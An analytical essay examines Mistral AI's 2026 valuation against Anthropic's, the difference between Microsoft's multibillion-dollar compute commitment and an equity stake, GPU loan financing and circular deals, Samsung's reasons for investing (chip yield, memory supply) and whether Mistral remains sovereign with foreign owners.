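Anthropic's valuation is 14 to 51 times its revenue, depending on the quarter used, so a fair comparison needs a similar gap between each company's funding round and its revenue date. Mistral's revenue target falls almost four months after its round. The closest equivalent for Anthropic is the July to September quarter, which ended about four months after its May round. On that basis, Mistral was valued at 24 times revenue and Anthropic at 14 times, so Mistral's multiple was about 70% higher.

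The true gap may be wider, because annual recurring revenue is based on the contracts in force on one day, while a quarter's revenue multiplied by four reflects the average over three months. Anthropic is growing so fast that its figure for the last day of the quarter would be higher than that average, which would put its multiple below 14.

However, the investors in May did not know what Anthropic would earn by September. They paid about 51 times revenue based on January to March, the last full quarter available to them. Mistral's investors may have paid a similar multiple of the revenue they could see. Anthropic's valuation looks cheaper now because its revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third.

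### Whether the price is too high

The case that the price is too high starts from how much Mistral would have to grow. Suppose an investor wants to triple its money in five years, and Mistral holds two more rounds in that time, each as dilutive as the Series D. Mistral's valuation would then have to reach about €86bn. By then it would be growing more slowly, and buyers might pay 10 times revenue instead of 24. At that multiple, Mistral would need annual revenue of about €8.6bn, ten times its target for the end of 2026, which means growing by 58% a year for five years. These assumptions are only illustrative, but milder ones still require years of fast growth. Even to double the investor's money, Mistral would need nearly seven times its target revenue.

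Revenue multiples also leave out costs. Mistral is building data centres, and renting out computing power takes far more capital than selling software, so each euro of cloud revenue probably leaves less profit. Bergqvist gave Reuters a revenue target but no profit figure, and Mistral has not published how much of the $1bn it expects from each product. If much of it will come from renting out computing power, a multiple of 24 is harder to justify than it would be for a company that mostly sells software.

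There are also good arguments that the price is reasonable. The €21bn includes €3bn in cash, so Mistral's revenue has to justify only the pre-money valuation of €18bn, which is about $21bn, or 21 times the revenue target. Bergqvist described Mistral as the fastest-growing company in Europe, with growth particularly in Asia and North America, so it may not depend on European customers alone. The price per share rose by about half in a year, less than in any earlier round, and revenue probably grew much faster over the same year.

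Mistral may also keep its customers more easily than its size suggests. In June the US government limited foreign access to two of Anthropic's advanced models. Organisations that worry about losing access to American AI have a reason to pay Mistral even if its models are not the best available. This makes Mistral's revenue more secure, but does not show how many such customers there are or how much they will spend.

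Mistral's valuation looks high relative to its revenue when compared with Anthropic's, but not unusually high for an AI company that is still growing quickly. This assessment depends heavily on whether Mistral reaches its revenue target. The investors would have paid about 30 times revenue if annual recurring revenue is $800m at the end of December, and about 20 times if it is $1.2bn. Growth in 2027 matters even more, because a company valued at 24 times revenue has to double its revenue to bring the multiple down to 12 at the same valuation.

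## Shares, orders and loans: whether Microsoft is an investor

On 21 July 2026, the day before the *Financial Times* named Samsung, Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing capacity in Europe. Some reporters treated the two stories as a series. In *Nach Microsoft könnte Samsung folgen* ("After Microsoft, Samsung could follow"), Gerke told readers of the German site Hardwareluxx to expect a "weitere Milliarden-Investition" (another investment in the billions). TechNews in Taiwan similarly opened its headline by saying that after Microsoft, Samsung is coming too. Not all German-language coverage made the link. APA left Microsoft out of its headline and opening.

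The trouble is the word "another". Samsung was negotiating to buy part of Mistral, while Microsoft had ordered computing power from it.

### Three ways to fund an AI company

An AI company that needs money for data centres can sell shares, find a customer who commits to paying for the capacity, or borrow.

| | What the provider gets | If the AI company fails | Does ownership change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
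| Buying shares | Part of the company and of any rise in its value | Shareholders come last and often lose everything | Yes, and the existing owners' percentages fall |
| Committing to buy capacity | The use of computers for an agreed period | The customer must find capacity elsewhere and may lose anything it paid in advance | No |
| Lending | Interest and repayment | Lenders come before shareholders and can seize pledged assets, but may still lose money | No, unless the lenders take over after a default |

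If Mistral's value tripled, a shareholder's stake would triple in value, but a customer would get the same computers and a lender would get the same interest. Shareholders also pay up front, while a customer with a capacity commitment usually pays as it uses the machines, so the AI company has to buy them first with money from another source.

Orders, loans and shares can overlap. A customer that pays years in advance is in effect lending the company money, which it repays in computing time. Some loans also turn into shares, and Microsoft's first payment to Mistral worked similarly.

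### Microsoft's €15m in 2024

Microsoft and Mistral announced a partnership in February 2024, when Mistral was ten months old. Microsoft would offer Mistral's models on Azure, its cloud service, and invest in the company. The Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune, reported a small investment on undisclosed terms. The Irish Times reported in *Microsoft strikes deal with Mistral in push beyond OpenAI* (2024) that Microsoft would take a minor stake.

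Microsoft then put the sum at €15m, and a spokesperson said it had invested without taking a stake. The company later clarified that the money would convert into shares in Mistral's next funding round, according to Reuters' *France had no prior knowledge of Microsoft's Mistral AI deal, official says* (2024). Both statements can be correct, because an investor with a convertible instrument owns no shares until it converts. The conversion price depends on the next round, so the two sides don't have to agree on a valuation straight away.

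The next round was the Series B, which valued Mistral at €5.8bn. At that valuation, €15m would have bought about 0.26% of the company. The two rounds since would have diluted that stake to about 0.19%, worth around €40m at the September 2026 valuation. Convertible instruments often give investors a discount on the share price, so the actual stake may be slightly larger.

Microsoft is therefore an investor in Mistral, but a very small one. It did not clearly become a shareholder before Samsung, because Samsung's venture arm invested in the same round in which Microsoft's money was due to convert into shares.

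### The agreement of July 2026

The new agreement is much larger. Microsoft and Mistral (2026) describe a "multibillion dollar commitment from Microsoft" to use part of Mistral's growing stock of GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models. Mistral is adding thousands of Vera Rubin GPUs, Nvidia's latest. Microsoft will use its part of the capacity to develop AI and run its cloud services.

Dastin reported for Reuters, in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, that Azure customers will also be able to build software in Mistral's French data centres. In return, Mistral gets a bigger sales channel. Microsoft has added Mistral's Medium 3.5 model and its document reader, OCR 4, to Foundry, a service for building AI applications, and the companies plan to pursue large customers together.

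Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Dastin that the agreement included no new financial stake. Mistral's finance chief, Bergqvist, confirmed to Landauro and Howcroft that Microsoft did not buy shares in September either.

The companies disclosed neither the exact value of the deal nor the amount of computing power, according to AFP's *Microsoft Bets Big on AI, Signs Multi-Billion-Dollar Pact With Mistral* (2026), and Mensch declined to give Dastin any specifics. "Multibillion" should mean at least $2bn. At the €20bn valuation in the July reports, $2bn would have bought nearly 9% of Mistral, but the deal was an order for capacity and gave Microsoft no stake.

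The "after Microsoft" headlines are right about the order of the news and right that two large foreign companies were backing Mistral with substantial sums, both of which help to pay for data centres. But anyone who read that Samsung might make "another" investment in the billions would reasonably have concluded that Microsoft had just bought a large part of the company. Gerke's headline is easier to defend because the German word *Investition* can also mean spending on equipment. Even in that sense, though, Mistral is buying the equipment and Microsoft is paying to use it.

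The Next Web's *Microsoft to fund Mistral’s European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* says the agreement "appears structured" without shares to avoid a competition review. In 2024 the European Commission said it had received the companies' first agreement and would analyse it, according to ITPro's *Microsoft’s Mistral AI partnership has EU regulators concerned*. The Next Web writes that the Commission looked at whether that deal gave Microsoft "decisive influence" over Mistral, the test for control in EU merger law.

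The Next Web cites no source for the motive, and Dastin's account of his interview with Smith and Mensch mentions no motive. The claim is unproven, and the agreement would look the same if Microsoft just needed more capacity in Europe. Leaving out shares would not reliably avoid a review either, because under EU merger rules a contract alone can give one company control over another.

### How a customer's contract supports a loan

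Mistral has to pay for its new chips before Microsoft can use them. A long contract with a strong customer makes it easier to borrow the money, usually in the following way:

1. The customer commits to several years of capacity and agrees to pay for it whether or not it uses all of it.
2. The AI company puts the chips and the contract into a separate subsidiary, which takes out the loan.
3. The banks add up the promised payments and subtract the cost of electricity, rent and staff. They lend an amount that the remaining cash can repay with a margin to spare.
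4. The subsidiary pledges the chips and the contract to the banks. If it stops repaying, the banks can take over both and collect the customer's payments themselves.
5. The loan runs out before the contract does, so the banks do not have to rely on the resale value of old chips.

Suppose a customer promises $300m a year for five years and the data centre costs $60m a year to run. That leaves $240m a year. If the banks want $1.30 of cash for every dollar of repayments and charge 7% interest, they can lend about $760m. Without the contract, they might count on only half of the revenue. The cash left over would then be $90m a year, and the loan would shrink to about $280m. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

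The banks then rely mostly on the customer's ability to pay. This helps a young company like Mistral if the customer is one of the big American cloud companies, most of which have credit ratings of AA- or above, according to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*.

Mistral announced a loan of about $830m on 30 March 2026. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the seven lending banks, describes it as the first "limited recourse" financing of GPU infrastructure in Europe. Limited recourse means that if the project fails, the banks can claim the project's assets and income but have few claims on the rest of the borrower's business. So the banks must have expected the data centre to earn enough to repay them.

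The loan has two parts, of about $720m and €94m, and helps pay for 13,800 Nvidia GB300 GPUs, according to Gide, Mistral's law firm on the deal. The loan works out to around $60,000 per GPU, but the full cost was presumably higher because the loan was only a contribution. The site, at Bruyères-le-Châtel near Paris, has a capacity of 44 megawatts, according to Quartz. Quartz also calls the loan Mistral's first debt, although the Series B had already included some debt.

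The French firm Eclairion, not Mistral, owns and runs the building, according to BeBeez's *Mistral AI raises $830m in debt financing for data center* (2026). The loan therefore pays mainly for computing equipment, which usually loses value much faster than a building.

Microsoft's contract cannot explain this loan, because the companies announced the contract almost four months after the loan. Nvidia's use of the data centre is a more likely explanation. Gide writes that the site "will notably be made available to Nvidia", which would make Nvidia a customer for the computing power of its own chips, and few tenants would reassure a bank more. But neither law firm gives a minimum payment or a length for Nvidia's use of the site, and Linklaters also mentions training Mistral's own models and those of its customers there. It is therefore only an inference that Nvidia's payments support the loan.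 Microsoft's contract could support the next loan, for the Vera Rubin GPUs.

### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier or customer funds a company that then trades with it. In July, the Bank of England gave the example of a technology company that invests in an AI company, which then buys the investor's products.

Suppose a chipmaker buys €100m of shares in an AI developer, and the developer spends the €100m on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker can report €100m of sales, but the cash is its own money coming back. In effect, it has swapped chips for shares. This can be a good trade if the developer later earns money from outside customers. If it does not, the chipmaker loses both the value of the shares and a customer, and its earlier sales will have overstated demand.

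Nvidia's relationship with Mistral fits the definition because Nvidia owns shares in Mistral and supplies its GPUs. But the money Nvidia paid for its shares could have covered only part of what Mistral buys. ASML provided €1.3bn of the €1.7bn Series C, which left €400m for Nvidia and the six other investors that Caisse des Dépôts lists. The bank loan for the GB300 GPUs was about €710m, much more than Nvidia could have invested in that round. Nvidia's contribution to the Series D is not public.

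Nvidia's use of the data centre may matter more than its shares in Mistral. If its payments cover most of the loan, Nvidia is in effect paying for its own chips in instalments, through Mistral and the banks. It booked the sale at the start, and its payments buy computing power that it may well need. But the sale would then be weaker evidence that other companies want its chips.

Samsung is both a shareholder in Mistral and a customer. According to *Samsung invests in Europe's most prominent AI startup, Mistral, to improve chips* (Shaik, 2026), Samsung will use Mistral's models in its chip operations to improve yields, the proportion of chips that work. Samsung pays Mistral in both roles, so no money returns to Samsung. But the arrangement could inflate Mistral's revenue, because a shareholder may buy more from a company, or pay higher prices, than it would otherwise. At 24 times revenue,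 every $10m a year that Samsung spends on Mistral's models would account for $240m of the valuation.

Money would flow back to Samsung if it also supplied Mistral. *Scale-up-Finanzierung* suggested in July that Samsung could ease Mistral's access to high-performance memory. This would hardly affect Samsung's results. Even if Mistral spent the entire €3bn from the Series D on Samsung memory, that would equal about 1.4% of Samsung's memory sales for the first nine months of 2026. But Mistral buys GPUs with the memory already mounted beside them, so most of the money would reach Samsung through Nvidia, and only if Nvidia had used Samsung's memory.

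Microsoft's case is the least circular of the three. The company invested €15m in Mistral and has committed to buying computing power worth more than 100 times that amount, so its investment cannot have financed Mistral's side of the trade.

Some of Mistral's lenders have overlapping roles too. BNP Paribas and Bpifrance own shares in Mistral and took part in the $830m loan, while HSBC is both a lender and a customer. Such overlaps are common in corporate banking and mostly harmless, but if Mistral failed, some institutions would be hurt in two ways at once.

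### The Bank of England's warning

In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank mainly worries that these arrangements connect previously separate parts of the financial system, so trouble in one can spread to others. Much of the borrowing goes through special-purpose companies, which the large cloud companies support with leases, purchase agreements and guarantees, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank puts the cloud companies' combined debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion.

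If demand for AI computing fell, Microsoft might let its contract with Mistral run out, and Mistral would have to find another user for the GPUs in a market with too many of them. If it couldn't, any banks that had lent on the expectation of a renewal would lose money. Mistral would order fewer chips from Nvidia, and the Mistral shares that Nvidia, Samsung and the others hold would fall in value. These losses would come at the same time, even if each company had considered its own risk acceptable.

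The usual reply is that these deals secure real supply and demand. In their announcement, Microsoft and Mistral say the agreement helps Microsoft meet growing demand for cloud and AI services, and Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice-president, cites "unprecedented demand" for AI infrastructure. All three companies profit if people believe this, so their statements are not strong evidence, and the behaviour of other companies is better evidence. AFP reports that several AI developers have begun selling computing power because advanced chips are scarce, and that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI agreed such a deal with Anthropic in May. In a shortage, it makes sense for a developer to want its chip supplier as a shareholder and for a cloud company to book capacity years ahead.

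The reply is convincing while the shortage lasts. The Bank noted in July that demand for older chips currently supports the case for longer useful lives, but that rapid innovation could shorten them. It also modelled a 45% fall in American share prices, and its earlier stress tests suggested that British banks could withstand the effects. In November it credited AI investment with supporting global growth. The Bank is concerned about how far a shock would spread, and does not argue that the demand is fake.

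Based on public evidence, circular deals seem to pose a moderate risk to Mistral. Microsoft is a strong customer but owns hardly any shares, and the banks' money came from outside these deals. Nvidia's role is harder to judge.

### The figures that would settle it

A few numbers would make the question much easier to answer, and Mistral has published none of them:

- **Each supplier's investment compared with its sales to Mistral.** If Nvidia had invested €100m and sold Mistral €2bn of chips, its own money would have paid for at most 5% of them. At 50%, the sales would say little about demand.
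- **The share of revenue that comes from shareholders.** ASML, Samsung, Nvidia and Microsoft are all both owners and customers. If they provided a twentieth of Mistral's revenue, the loop would barely matter, but at two-fifths the revenue multiple would be hard to trust.
- **The source of the loan repayments.** The important figures are how much of the $830m the contracted payments cover, how much of that comes from Nvidia, and whether the loan ends before the contracts do.
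- **The terms of Microsoft's commitment.** These include its length, the minimum payment, any money paid in advance and Microsoft's rights to cancel.

If Microsoft's commitment is worth $2bn over five years, it will bring in $400m a year once the GPUs are running, equal to 40% of Mistral's $1bn revenue target. Bergqvist did not tell Reuters whether the target includes any of this money.

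## Why a chipmaker buys a stake in an AI developer

Financial investors such as PSG Equity and Advent gain from the Series D only if their shares rise in value. Strategic investors such as Samsung and ASML usually want a profit too, but also expect the investment to help their own business, for example by improving their products or winning them a customer. Anthropic (2026) separated the two groups when it announced its Series H round in May, listing the investment firms first and then naming Samsung, Micron and SK hynix, the three largest makers of memory chips, as "strategic infrastructure partners".

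Companies often call large investments strategic, so the word alone is weak evidence of a business benefit. Samsung has announced one benefit, the use of Mistral's models in its chip operations. Journalists and unnamed industry sources have inferred another, that Samsung will supply Mistral with memory chips, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

### Mistral's models in Samsung's factories

Under the September partnership, Samsung will use Mistral's products, including its flagship model Mistral Large, to build customised models for its chip business. It plans to use them to find defects and adjust equipment, for both memory chips and processors. The chip division will combine its own engineering and manufacturing data with Mistral's technology, according to 박, and it recently hired two senior specialists, one in computer vision and one in data engineering.

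장 (2026), in *[유미's 픽] ASML 이어 삼성도 베팅…'프랑스 AI' 미스트랄, 반도체 핵심 파트너로 급부상*, reports that Samsung's chip division led the investment. Samsung's venture arm made the earlier investment, in 2024. Venture arms mostly look for promising start-ups, so the change fits the view that Samsung now wants the technology for its own use.

Chips are made on wafers, thin discs of silicon that go through hundreds of steps over several months. If one machine drifts slightly out of adjustment, it can spoil many wafers before the final tests reveal the problem. Inspection tools photograph the wafers along the way, and the machines keep logs. A model that connects a pattern of defects to one machine's log could let engineers stop that machine weeks earlier.

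Chipmakers already use statistics and image recognition for this, so Mistral's models have to do better than those tools. A language model can probably add the most with written information, such as maintenance notes and engineers' reports.

### What a small gain in yield is worth

Suppose a wafer holds 500 chips and costs $10,000 to process. At a yield of 80%, the factory gets 400 working chips for $25 each. At 81% it gets 405, and the wafer still costs $10,000. If each chip sells for $60, the five extra chips bring in $300. A factory that processes 100,000 wafers a month would earn another $360m a year, almost all of it profit. (These figures are invented.)

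If Samsung had made 1% more working memory chips in the first nine months of 2026 and prices had stayed the same, its sales would have been about €2.1bn higher. An increase of half a percent would have added roughly €1bn, the highest figure in the July reports for its investment in Mistral.

Higher yield is especially valuable now because chip prices are high and Samsung can sell every additional chip. But an established product may already have a yield so high that little is left to gain, while new products offer more room for improvement. Samsung would also struggle to tell how much of any gain came from Mistral's models, because its engineers are always working on yield in other ways.

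### Why the data stay on Samsung's servers

A model in an outside cloud normally has to process a customer's documents to produce an answer. The provider can promise not to keep them, but the customer can't easily check whether it has kept that promise. Many businesses accept that risk for office work.

Chip manufacturing data are more sensitive. A process recipe sets out the temperatures, gases and timings for each step, and a competitor who obtained it could skip years of trial and error. The competitor could also use yield figures to see which of Samsung's products were in trouble. 박 adds that South Korean law protects many of the chip division's technologies as "national core technology", so Samsung can't simply feed them into an outside AI service.

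Samsung will therefore run the models on its own servers. According to 박, this could let the company use AI more in core engineering work where security had limited its use.

The need for secrecy explains why Samsung wanted a model it could install, but not why it chose Mistral. Other developers also publish open-weight models, and Samsung could have downloaded one without buying any shares. 장 suggests that Mistral was attractive because it had experience with ASML and hardly competes with Samsung. Samsung had earlier worked with Naver, a South Korean internet company, on an AI chip called Mach, but the two stopped in 2024, reportedly after disagreeing about how competitive the product was and where to sell it. An industry source also told 장 that Samsung wants to build its own staff's skills by working with Mistral. These explanations are plausible, but they come from outsiders.

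### ASML's results so far

ASML has worked with Mistral for a year longer than Samsung has, so its experience is the best available guide to what Samsung might get. It makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on wafers. ASML (2026) describes three areas of joint work:

- **Correcting patterns before printing.** Light blurs very small shapes, so engineers distort the original pattern in advance to make the printed one come out right. ASML and Mistral are trying to improve these corrections and produce them faster. In January 2026 ASML completed early validation of its first generative AI feature for this with a customer.
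- **Inspecting wafers.** Electron beams show tiny defects but work slowly. AI can sharpen the images and choose where to look, which lets a machine inspect more wafers in the same time.
- **Diagnosing faults.** In early pilots, AI identified certain faults in ASML's machines more than 70% faster than before, with the same accuracy as engineers.

The 70% cut in diagnosis time is the only measured result of the joint work that either chip company has published. ASML doesn't say which faults the figure covers, how many cases it tested or how long diagnosis took before. Diagnosis is also only part of a repair. If engineers need ten hours to find a fault and twenty to fix it, cutting diagnosis time by 70% shortens the repair from 30 hours to 23, or by less than a quarter. ASML also owns part of Mistral, so it benefits from good publicity about the company.

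ASML mentions other successes with AI, including better settings for the light source in its most advanced machines, but does not attribute them to Mistral. Mistral AI's *ASML and Mistral* (2026) lists more uses, such as catching software problems early and writing technical documentation, but gives no measurements.

Samsung has published no results, which is unsurprising three months after the agreement because a change to a chip process can take months to show up in finished chips. We can infer little about yield from ASML's results, which concern machines and their maintenance. Yield depends on how hundreds of steps work together in a customer's factory.

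### Why buy shares as well as software

Samsung could have had most of these benefits as an ordinary customer. The investment bank Jefferies made this objection to ASML's investment in 2025, according to the news article *ASML CEO*. Thousands of large companies use AI in product development without owning shares in the developer, and Jefferies didn't believe ASML needed shares either.

ASML replied in effect that it wanted more than "a traditional vendor-client relationship", and its chief executive called the partnership the best way to capture the opportunity. An analyst in TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* argued that ASML's software for correcting circuit patterns would benefit from models that handle images as well as text, so the investment fits ASML's habit of owning the technologies its machines depend on.

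A customer has some good general reasons to become a shareholder. Mistral will learn about chip manufacturing from Samsung's engineers and may be able to sell some of that knowledge to others. As a shareholder, Samsung would get a small part of the gain. The investment also helps to keep Mistral in business, which matters to Samsung because it is building Mistral's models into its factories. An AI developer with few engineers to spare is also likely to send good ones to its lead investor.

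ASML's seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee also lets it advise on the company's technology. Samsung mentions no such seat in its statement.

Jefferies' objection still has some merit. A detailed contract can cover engineers' time, confidentiality and the right to keep using a model if its developer fails. Owning shares makes the relationship closer, but Samsung would not have needed to buy hundreds of millions of euros' worth just to get Mistral's software running.

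### The April meetings and the memory theory

The theory that Samsung's investment is partly about memory predates the first reports of an investment by months. Three days after Mensch visited Hwaseong in April, The Korea Times' *Samsung, Mistral AI discuss cooperation in AI memory sector* described the visit as part of Mistral's effort to secure a stable supply of chips.

An unnamed industry official told the newspaper that Mistral "appears to be pursuing" talks with Samsung to secure a reliable supply of chips while memory was scarce. The official linked this to Samsung's recent discussions with Lisa Su, head of the chip designer AMD. The word "appears" suggests the official was guessing at Mistral's aims from outside, and the newspaper quotes neither company.

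In July, Leprince-Ringuet wrote that an investment from Samsung would give Mistral "a significant strategic asset" because memory chips were in short supply. After the September announcement, 박 and 장 both described Mistral as a possible future customer for Samsung's chips, although 장 added that no memory supply contract had been confirmed.

The April meetings are reasonable evidence that Mistral was interested in Samsung's memory, but not that the later investment secured a supply of it. Samsung's September statement covers the use of AI in its factories and does not mention supplying memory to Mistral.

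### What high-bandwidth memory does

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor has to read the model's weights from memory. The processor can usually do the arithmetic faster than the weights arrive, so memory speed often limits how fast the model answers.

Suppose a model's weights take up 100 gigabytes and the processor needs all of them for every token. Memory that delivers 500 gigabytes a second allows five tokens a second for a single user. At 8,000 gigabytes a second, the same model can produce 80. (In practice, one reading of the weights can serve many users at once.)

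HBM reaches such speeds because thousands of connections link each stack of chips to the processor beside it, a construction that makes it expensive. According to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), the market researcher TrendForce puts the 2027 price of HBM4, the latest generation, at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit. At those prices, an AI processor with 288 gigabytes would contain about $6,900 to $12,700 worth of HBM.

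HBM also takes up more factory capacity per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM, so making more of it leaves less for other products.

### How scarce memory is

Worldwide DRAM revenue reached nearly $200bn in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier, while shipments rose by only about 4%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. These figures imply that the average price was about 4.5 times as high as a year before.

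Prices are still rising, though more slowly. TrendForce forecast that fourth-quarter contract prices would rise 10–15% for ordinary DRAM and 15–20% for NAND flash, the chips that store data in solid-state drives, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). EconoTimes also reports TrendForce's DRAM forecasts for each quarter of 2027, which together amount to a further rise of 8–31% by the end of that year.

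In August, TrendForce estimated in *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) that memory would make up 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It expected their total capital spending to grow by half in 2027, so the amount spent on everything except memory would fall by about 9%.

Some buyers may face shortages as well as high prices. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expected DRAM supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% over the next two to three quarters. This forecast probably refers to the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts, because total shipments were still growing in the third quarter.

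### Whether a stake gets Mistral any memory

The argument behind the memory theory has four steps:

1. Memory is scarce.
2. Memory makers therefore choose which customers to serve.
3. Samsung may favour a company in which it owns shares.
4. Samsung's investment will therefore help Mistral to get memory.

The figures clearly support the claim that memory is scarce, and there is good evidence that manufacturers choose their customers. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* that by the end of July, Samsung had signed five-year supply agreements with five leading data-centre customers and was close to signing with five more. In *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, Han (2026) expected agreements like these to worsen the shortage in 2027 because they leave less memory for other buyers.

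Long contracts limit what Samsung can do for a new partner. In October it reportedly had five-year contracts for 70% of its general-purpose DRAM and all of its HBM (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung secures its profits for the next 5 years amid AI boom*). A month later, *Samsung's memory chip production capacity through 2029 is already booked* (Shaik, 2026) relayed a report that customers had booked most of Samsung's memory capacity through 2029. If these reports are right, Samsung has some ordinary DRAM left to allocate but no HBM, unless it expands production or a customer gives up its share. Mistral could be one of the contract customers, but its data centres are small compared with those of the others.

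Samsung's shares in Mistral give it little reason to offer cheap memory. Suppose it sold Mistral memory for €100m below the market price and Mistral's value rose by the same amount. Samsung's 4.8% stake would gain €4.8m. Giving Mistral priority on orders at the full market price would cost Samsung far less, and during a shortage this could be more useful to Mistral than a discount.

The argument is weakest in assuming that Mistral buys much memory. The Nvidia systems that the March loan helped fund come with the HBM already mounted. Nvidia chooses the HBM supplier and negotiates the price, often long before Mistral places an order. The systems also include Nvidia's Grace processors, which have their own memory beside them.

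Samsung already supplies Nvidia directly with HBM, DRAM and foundry services, and is reportedly expanding its shipments of storage chips, according to *Samsung's NVIDIA partnership deepens with next-gen NAND shipments* (Farooqui, 2026). More HBM for Nvidia could mean more GPUs, but Nvidia would decide which customers got them. Nvidia's stake in Mistral therefore probably matters more to Mistral's GPU supply than Samsung's does.

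### Where Samsung could still help

Mistral also needs ordinary servers to prepare training data, run databases and carry out many of the tasks that AI agents start. These servers use DRAM modules, and cloud companies have been ordering more of them as agents spread, according to *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026). Manufacturers have shifted production towards these modules but still can't match demand. Server makers usually buy the memory, but a large customer can arrange its own supply and have the server maker install it. A promise of memory from Samsung could therefore keep a data centre on schedule.

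Samsung could also supply solid-state drives. A developer needs them to store training data and to save copies of a model during training, so that a breakdown does not destroy weeks of work. Demand for high-capacity drives is rising, and TrendForce expected NAND prices to rise faster than DRAM prices at the end of 2026.

In the longer term, Mistral might design its own AI chip. It would then have to arrange the HBM itself, and Samsung could manufacture the chip as well as supply the memory. NDTV reported that Mensch told CNBC in May that the idea was interesting and Mistral was not ruling it out, but NDTV still described this as a plan. Digital Today reported that he went further in the same interview, saying the time for Mistral's own chips will come and they could reduce the cost of running its models. He also said that Mistral relied on Nvidia for now. A new AI chip usually takes several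 years to develop, so this would have little effect on Mistral's supply before the end of the decade. But if customers have already booked most of Samsung's capacity through 2029, it makes sense to start talking early.

Selling memory to Mistral is a weak reason for Samsung to invest. Mistral aims to have 200 megawatts of computing capacity across Europe by the end of 2027, according to Linklaters. By May, Anthropic had signed agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom for up to ten gigawatts, fifty times as much. Samsung also doesn't need to invest to win customers while it can sell all the memory it makes. A loyal customer would be worth more once the memory shortage ends and memory makers have to compete for orders again.

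### Micron's deal with Anthropic

Leprince-Ringuet compared the possible Samsung investment with the investment in Anthropic that Micron, an American memory maker, had announced in June. As part of the deal described in Micron (2026), Micron bought shares in Anthropic's Series H, the companies signed a supply agreement for memory and storage, their engineers will study how to improve memory for Anthropic's models, and Micron uses Claude models in engineering and manufacturing. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said the partnership would help to "secure the supply we need".

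Samsung and Mistral have announced a share purchase and the use of Mistral's models, but no supply agreement or joint work on memory had become public by early December 2026. They may have a confidential supply agreement, because memory makers do not always name their customers. Micron's supply agreement with Anthropic is public, but its value and the size of the investment are not, according to The Next Web's *Micron and Anthropic sign a multi-year AI memory supply deal*.

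Samsung has linked shares to memory supply before, in a much smaller deal. In August it settled a six-year patent dispute with Netlist, an American company that designs memory modules. *삼성전자, 넷리스트와 6년 특허분쟁 끝…AI 메모리 협력 재개* (권, 2026) reports that Netlist gained the right to buy up to $300m of memory a year for five years, and that Samsung agreed to buy ten million Netlist shares for $1m. The patents were the main reason for that deal, which limits the comparison, but it shows that a supply right can specify a buyer, a yearly maximum and an end date. No such terms are public for Mistral, so the claim that the investment secures memory for it remains speculation.

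### A bet on Mistral or on the whole market

Samsung now has ties to three AI developers that compete with one another. In October 2025 Samsung (2025) announced a letter of intent with OpenAI to supply memory for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. The two companies projected that Stargate would need up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. A letter of intent usually does not oblige either side to buy or sell. Other Samsung companies agreed to work on data centres, including floating ones, and to resell OpenAI's services in South Korea.

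Samsung invested in Anthropic in May 2026. Anthropic said its relationships with Samsung and two other memory makers would help it expand its computing capacity reliably. In *Samsung, SK hynix back Anthropic in $65B round*, Korea JoongAng Daily expected the investment to prepare the way for a deal to design or manufacture Anthropic's own AI chips.

| Deal | Shares bought | Chip supply announced | Use of the developer's models |
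| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung and OpenAI, October 2025 | None mentioned | Letter of intent for memory | Samsung was considering wider use of ChatGPT |
| Samsung and Anthropic, May 2026 | Yes | General aim, no specific agreement | None mentioned |
| Micron and Anthropic, June 2026 | Yes | Signed supply agreement | Claude in engineering and manufacturing |
| Samsung and Mistral, September 2026 | Yes, as lead investor | None | Mistral Large in chip operations |

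The case for betting on the whole market is that Samsung can sell memory to whichever developer wins. Owning shares in both Anthropic and Mistral also protects it somewhat against choosing the wrong one. But a fall in demand for AI as a whole would hurt its memory sales and both investments.

But Samsung hardly needed Mistral's shares to bet on AI. Its memory sales in the first nine months of 2026 were more than 200 times the €1bn reported in July. Whether demand for AI keeps growing or collapses, Samsung will gain or lose far more on memory than on its Mistral investment.

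The Mistral deal makes more sense as a bet that Mistral will be useful to Samsung. Samsung led the round, its chip division was in charge, and the announced work takes place in its factories. Its public plans with OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, are mainly about supplying chips or computing capacity. Diplomacy may also have played a part, since the companies signed during a state visit, but 장 notes that neither Samsung nor the two governments have said so.

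A strategic investor can also benefit overall from an investment that loses money. If Samsung lost all of a €1bn stake, producing 0.5% more working memory chips would recover the loss in about nine months at 2026 prices.

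## Whether Mistral is still sovereign with foreign owners

Sovereign AI is AI that a state or organisation can keep using and controlling without another country's or supplier's consent. European politicians who call for it often mean Mistral, whose owners now include Samsung as well as Nvidia and several American investment firms. Samsung's shares probably give it no power to cut off Mistral's customers. Mistral's dependence on American chips, which predates Samsung's investment, is a more serious weakness.

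### Five meanings of sovereignty

The phrase runs together at least five questions, and Mistral does better on some than on others.

| Question | Mistral's position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Who owns the company? | Founders, staff and investors from Europe, America and Asia |
| Who controls its decisions? | The founders, according to the company in 2025 |
| Whose law applies? | French and EU law for Mistral itself, and American law for its Nvidia chips and Microsoft's services |
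| Who can run the models? | For open-weight models, anyone who has downloaded them |
| Who supplies the chips? | Nvidia, an American company |

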